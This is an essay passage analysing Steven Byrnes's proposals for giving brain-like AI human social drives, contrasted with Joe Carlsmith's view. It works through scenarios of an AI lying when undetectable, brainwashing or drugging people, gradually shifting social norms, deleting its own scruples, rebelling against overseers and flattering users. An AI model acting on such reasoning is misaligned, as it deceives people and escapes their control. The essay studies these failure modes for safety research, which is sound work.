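An AI with human sympathy might feel it for the wrong beings. The innate detectors that trigger people's sympathy reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria, but people disagree about many cases in between, such as flies. If an AI's detectors missed people, it might care as little about our welfare as we do about bacteria's. If they reacted too readily, it might use resources to comfort teddy bears instead of helping people.

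Good detectors wouldn't fully determine which beings a mind cares about, because learning also affects this. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post about bees or finding that all their friends now care. Byrnes also speculates that realistic images generally seemed alive to adults in the Near East until some time between 1300 and 800 BC. This would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols. If he is right, people with much the same innate detectors have differed greatly in what seemed alive to them.

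People also change whom they sympathize with to suit themselves, often without noticing, because shutting out a miserable person ends the discomfort of sympathy. A powerful AI would know about far more misery than any person does, so it could have more reason to look away. Byrnes already wants to reward the AI for paying attention to people, which would help because the AI would lose that reward by looking away. But designers would have to make the reward strong enough to compete with the discomfort, and tests on an AI that had encountered only a little misery might not show whether it was strong enough.

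### Happiness that nobody asked for

Even if the AI cared about the right beings, it might want the wrong thing for them. Byrnes thinks sympathy reward leads, roughly, to a wish for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, whatever else they want. An AI with only this wish might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, an example he also uses in his criticism of LeCun's design. It might also kill everyone and fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Byrnes grants that worse futures are possible, but he thinks the vast majority of people would reject this one. Some people want to keep living normal lives and others want to transform themselves, and he would like both groups to be able to do so.

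Most people feel sympathy without wanting to drug their friends. Byrnes's explanation is that approval reward counteracts that kind of impulse by leading people to take pride in being considerate, respect what others want, and adopt social norms as their own. If so, an AI with only one of these drives could be much more dangerous than an AI with both. This is a problem for any plan to copy a single benevolent drive, including Hinton's maternal instinct, unless something else in the AI makes it respect people's wishes.

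### Honesty when nobody can check

Keeping a brain-like AI benign therefore depends heavily on approval reward, and Byrnes was long unsure whether approval reward would still work in an AI that nobody can supervise. Some of his colleagues think people mostly act to maximize their future prestige. Byrnes thinks this theory explains less than they suppose, but an AI with such a motive would be disastrous. It could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could feel more adoration than any human ever has.

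Fear of getting caught is another motive that power would weaken. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could find lies with almost no chance of exposure, so shame would deter it no better than fines deterred the sales AI after the firm reduced its checks.

The optimist asks Byrnes to examine his own motive. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he will readily contradict someone in public when he is confident that he is right, knowing that they will be annoyed and think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, he would probably do the reverse. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears falling short of that.

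People can take pride in an action even if the judge they have in mind could never find out about it. Some people think about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't try to manipulate the character into liking them. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes explains how this kind of pride could also protect a real judge from manipulation. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who loves honesty. Hugh would be pleased if Alex tricked him into thinking Alex was honest. But when Alex is deciding whether to do it, he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan.

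Suppose Alex expects 5 units of approval from the real Hugh if the trick works and 3 if he is honest. Based on this approval alone, he would choose the trick. But if the imagined Hugh's reaction adds −6 to the trick and 2 to honesty, the totals are −1 and 5, and Alex stays honest. He does so even if he is certain the trick would work, because the imagined reaction doesn't depend on the chance of discovery. Byrnes admits that other considerations could still outweigh it.

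This seems a good answer to the claim that social motives must collapse once nobody can check, but it doesn't show that they would last. One commenter objected that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, no feedback will correct it. The pessimist in Byrnes's notes suspects that pride needs occasional contact with people who might really catch you, since people's behavior deteriorates in isolation and when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble despite holding plenty of power in Singapore for 30 years. This is weak evidence, because Lee still had to deal with voters, colleagues and other governments, and his government detained opponents without trial. Byrnes hopes that people's need for such contact depends on some setting that designers could change in an AI, but nobody has identified one.

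He concludes that some of these motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they arise only under certain conditions.

### How outcomes could defeat conduct

An AI with both drives would want certain outcomes, such as happier people, and would also want to behave in certain ways, such as following society's norms. The pessimist worries that the desire for outcomes will eventually override the desire to follow norms, because the AI could gradually change the norms.

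Suppose an AI gains 2 units of reward for each step it moves society's customs towards constant bliss, but loses 10 times the square of the distance it moves them from what people are used to. A full step would bring 2 − 10 = −8, so the AI refuses to take it. A tenth of a step brings 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, the most it can gain from one move. Once people are used to the change, the AI measures the next move from the new custom, so another tenth of a step brings the same gain. After ten moves, it has taken the full step it would have refused at the start.

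The optimist replies that an AI committed to good conduct needn't be so short-sighted. Human customs drift because nobody is in charge of them, but a single powerful AI could notice where its small changes were leading and object to the whole pattern. In the example, an AI that always measured from the original customs would stop after the first tenth of a step.

An AI that judged every change against a fixed baseline of human customs would also resist changes for the better. If the baseline were the customs of 1700, it would have defended slavery. Byrnes calls the choice of whether to lock in some of an AI's values the value drift dilemma. If designers don't lock any in, they can't predict what the AI will want after great changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they prevent moral growth and make the AI brittle when the world changes. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable,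 but leans towards not locking values in, because people already live that way. He would trust the AI to use its foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. That is reasonable if the AI starts with good values, but it does nothing to correct bad ones.

The optimist also argues that there should be a range of strengths at which sympathy reward matters without overriding everything else. If it is overwhelmingly strong, it leads to ruthless pursuit of bliss, and if it is vanishingly weak, it does nothing. The pessimist partly accepts this argument but points out that nobody knows where the range is.

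The range of safe weights may also shift as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose an AI's pride makes it lose 100 units of reward when it overrides a person's wishes, while its sympathy earns it 1 unit for each unit of pleasure it gives. It respects people's wishes while it can force at most 50 units of pleasure on anyone, but stops if it invents a way to give 5,000. Designers could prevent this by setting the weight on sympathy below 0.02, but the AI would then gain less than 0.2 from relieving an ordinary pain of 10 units, and might make little effort to do so. It would work better if the penalty from pride grew with the size of the intrusion, or if the AI refused to override people's wishes for any amount of pleasure, but designers would have to know how to produce either trait.

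Byrnes ends up thinking that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but that an AI could still fail this way in practice.

### Pride in honesty

Byrnes's tentative answer to these worries is to give the AI an innate dislike of confusion, which he hopes will grow into pride in honesty. He doesn't think the dislike is useful for safety by itself, since an AI with almost any goal has reason to avoid confusion. An AI could also understand the world well and still lie, so the plan depends on the dislike turning into a wish to be clear and truthful with others.

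Besides coming to admire people who make things clear, the AI might feel that others must enjoy an explanation as much as it does, like a child who begs an uninterested adult to watch a video game. Byrnes used to attribute this feeling to a mistaken belief that other minds are like one's own. If that is the only cause, an intelligent AI will soon correct the mistake and lose the wish to share. He now leans towards some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which involves no false belief, so the wish would be more likely to last. He is still quite uncertain and says that settling the question seems very important.

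Pride with this origin has an advantage over a plain wish for approval, because deceiving people would not make a muddled explanation clearer to the AI itself. But the wish to be truthful with others still depends on the social part of the mechanism, which is the part Byrnes understands least.

Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to every book and website, try to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI, and tell people what it found, including what they didn't want to hear. It wouldn't carry out the plans itself, so people would still make the decisions, which limits the damage from small errors in its values. This also delays some of the technological changes that might upset its values, though he notes that philosophical thinking alone can change how a mind sees the world.

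Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but it is his favourite because every other plan he can think of seems worse. People might not believe the AI, or it might become so persuasive that they would believe anything it told them. It would escape and act on its own if it cared too much about the future, and it wouldn't concentrate on what was important if it cared too little. He tentatively expects that a level of concern between the two is possible, since some people seem to manage it.

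His deepest doubt is that the plan is so roundabout. The pessimist asks whether such a convoluted design could survive new technologies, huge differences in power and an AI's ability to rewrite itself. The optimist suspects that the plan is a special case of some simpler principle, which researchers could find and use to design something better. If nobody finds that principle, researchers will have to rely on little more than introspection, much of it from one unusually scrupulous person.

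### Where the human example stops helping

Byrnes told Dai that his basic reason for hope is that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs can too. If people can't, he says, we are doomed in any case. This shows at most that a good outcome is possible, because some people help while others make things worse, and both groups include brilliant people. Byrnes gives the examples of the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was a good person as far as he knows, and the physicist William Shockley, whom he despises.

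A commenter on Byrnes's post about Alex and Hugh suggested that limited intelligence might be a necessary part of what makes some people helpful. That limit couldn't be relied on to keep an AI helpful, because someone would copy the AI's design and remove the limit. Byrnes replied that he studies people to learn what a brain can do, much as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds and then built an aeroplane that didn't look like a bird. This is a fair description of research, but it gives up on using people to predict how an AI would behave, which was the most comforting use of the human example.

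In Byrnes's account of sympathy, people understand others' feelings by briefly recreating them, so an AI that lacks a human body or some human emotion might misread feelings it can't recreate. He thinks designers might therefore have to include some spite after all, at a very low level or only during training, unless they find a way around the problem.

An AI that thinks quickly could be alone for much longer than it seems to people. If it thought 100 times as fast as a person and talked to someone once a day, it would experience more than three months between conversations. If pride does need regular contact with real people, a schedule that looked sociable to the AI's designers could amount to solitary confinement. Copies of the AI could keep each other company, but another commenter asked what would happen if an AI came to want the approval of its own copies instead of people's. The copies'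 opinions could then drift together, and no outsider's disapproval would matter to them.

Self-modification could make both good and bad ideals more powerful. Byrnes thinks that what people want to want comes largely from approval reward, because they would like to have the desires that their friends and heroes admire. Someone who is proud of being patient may still shout at the children. An AI with the same pride could delete its temper and might become more patient than any person, but a fanatical AI could just as easily delete its mercy. People often fall short of terrible ideals because they get tired, hungry or sorry for someone, and an AI might remove these obstacles. Byrnes thinks that if his plans work at all, an AI would choose to keep the motives they gave it, but he says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

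A brain-like AI would fall outside the human range in several relevant ways, so we could not conclude that it would act like us just because it is like us in other ways. To predict its behavior, researchers would need to know which features of people make them kind, and whether those features would still have this effect without a human body, at a different speed and with far more power. Answering these questions would require the theory of drives and experience that Byrnes compares to an unwritten textbook.

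He plans to look for part of this theory in the large literature on personality, because he believes people differ mainly in the strengths of their innate drives and reflexes. He compares the genetic settings behind those strengths to an AI's source code, and the adult to the trained model. Unlike twin studies, a good theory might identify which settings tend to produce a truthful person and which tend to produce a flatterer. Even a complete theory of ordinary personalities would need further support before anyone applied it to a mind that could copy and rewrite itself.

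### Safe without being like us

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether an AI needs human-like motives to be safe. His essay responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce superintelligent AIs with strange drives that lead to human extinction. Carlsmith counts motives as human-like if they are built from human concepts. An AI that wanted only paperclips, as people understand the word, would meet this standard, which is quite different from Byrnes's.

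Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and turn down every chance to seize power, rather than AIs that pursue goals for the distant future. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong goals of that kind could create a worthless world if it pursued them to the limit, but he thinks a refusal can tolerate more error than a goal can. He compares the two to recognizing pictures of cats and creating the most catlike picture possible. A program with a slightly odd idea of cats can recognize nearly all of them, but a search for the most catlike picture will exaggerate the oddity.

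He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty may do the same for the second. Schmonesty would fail to do so only if it differed from honesty in a situation where the difference matters. Two honest people have slightly different ideas of honesty, and we don't usually conclude that one of them will betray us.

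Carlsmith also argues that even an AI with perfect values about the long-term future would probably take over if it easily could, because it would expect to do better than fallible people. Matching those values exactly therefore wouldn't keep people in control. A commitment about the AI's own present actions would help. For example, an AI that refuses to lie won't tell one lie now to prevent five later, though an AI that wanted the fewest possible lies might. Byrnes hopes pride can produce a similar commitment.

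Both of them therefore face the problem that an AI's goals may override or get around its limits on how it acts. People will want AIs to pursue some distant outcomes, such as making money over ten years. An AI that refuses to lie might find a way to take over without lying. If the refusal is too weak, a large enough gain will outweigh it, and if it is too strong, the AI may be too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith would also limit the AI's opportunities to seize power, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on its motives. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help make their successors safe.

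Aversion to risk might also keep an AI with alien goals from rebelling. A commenter on Byrnes's notes, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, suggested training AIs to prefer a small certain payment to a gamble on world domination. Byrnes replied with a case in which every option is risky. An AI can either rebel, with a 50 per cent chance of success, or honestly advise people how to stop a dangerous rival AI. If the rebellion fails or people ignore the advice, the rival destroys the AI. However averse to risk the AI is, honesty can be the better choice only if people are more than 50 per cent likely to take the advice, because the AI would gain more from a successful rebellion than from successful advice.

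Carlsmith himself says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power when they have strange drives "seems extremely dangerous", and that people should try extremely hard not to bet on it. An AI with strange motives is harder to predict in new situations, and one that already wanted power might behave well in training to hide it. The AI would also have to be very reliable. If it had 10,000 separate chances to seize power and refused each with a probability of 99.99 per cent, it would refuse them all only about 37 per cent of the time. Carlsmith expects that well-behaved copies could help deal with a few that went wrong, but because copies share the same motives, a situation that tempted one might tempt them all.

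Part of his optimism comes from current AIs, which learn human concepts early from human writing and whose good behaviour carries over fairly well to new situations. A brain-like AI could learn those concepts too, but in Byrnes's view it wouldn't pick up the behaviour. He also thinks that an obedient assistant would be harder to build than his truth-seeking AI and less useful. An AI that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval would brainwash them. Even an AI proud of being helpful might flatter people, because few of them consider persistent disagreement helpful.

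### How close the match must be

How closely an AI's values must match human values depends on how much it will decide for itself. If people meant to let it shape the whole future, its values would have to be very close to theirs. Nobody knows whether even an exact copy of human drives would be enough, because those drives developed in people who had rivals, needed friends and couldn't rewrite themselves, and a more powerful AI might not have the same limits.

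An AI that only advised people could differ from them far more. It could lack a sense of humour and a love of music, as long as it told the truth, accepted correction and refused to seize power. It would have to be more reliable than people on those three points, since many people with normal social instincts lie to keep their jobs and some have overthrown governments. An AI with quite alien tastes could therefore be safe enough in this role, while an accurate copy of an average person's drives might not be.

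The looser standard applies only while people can check the AI's advice and overrule it. As the AI became more persuasive, or as people got used to approving whatever it proposed, its own values would determine more of what happened. Designers might come to need a closer match to human values even though they had never decided to hand over control, and by then the AI might be able to stop them from improving the match.
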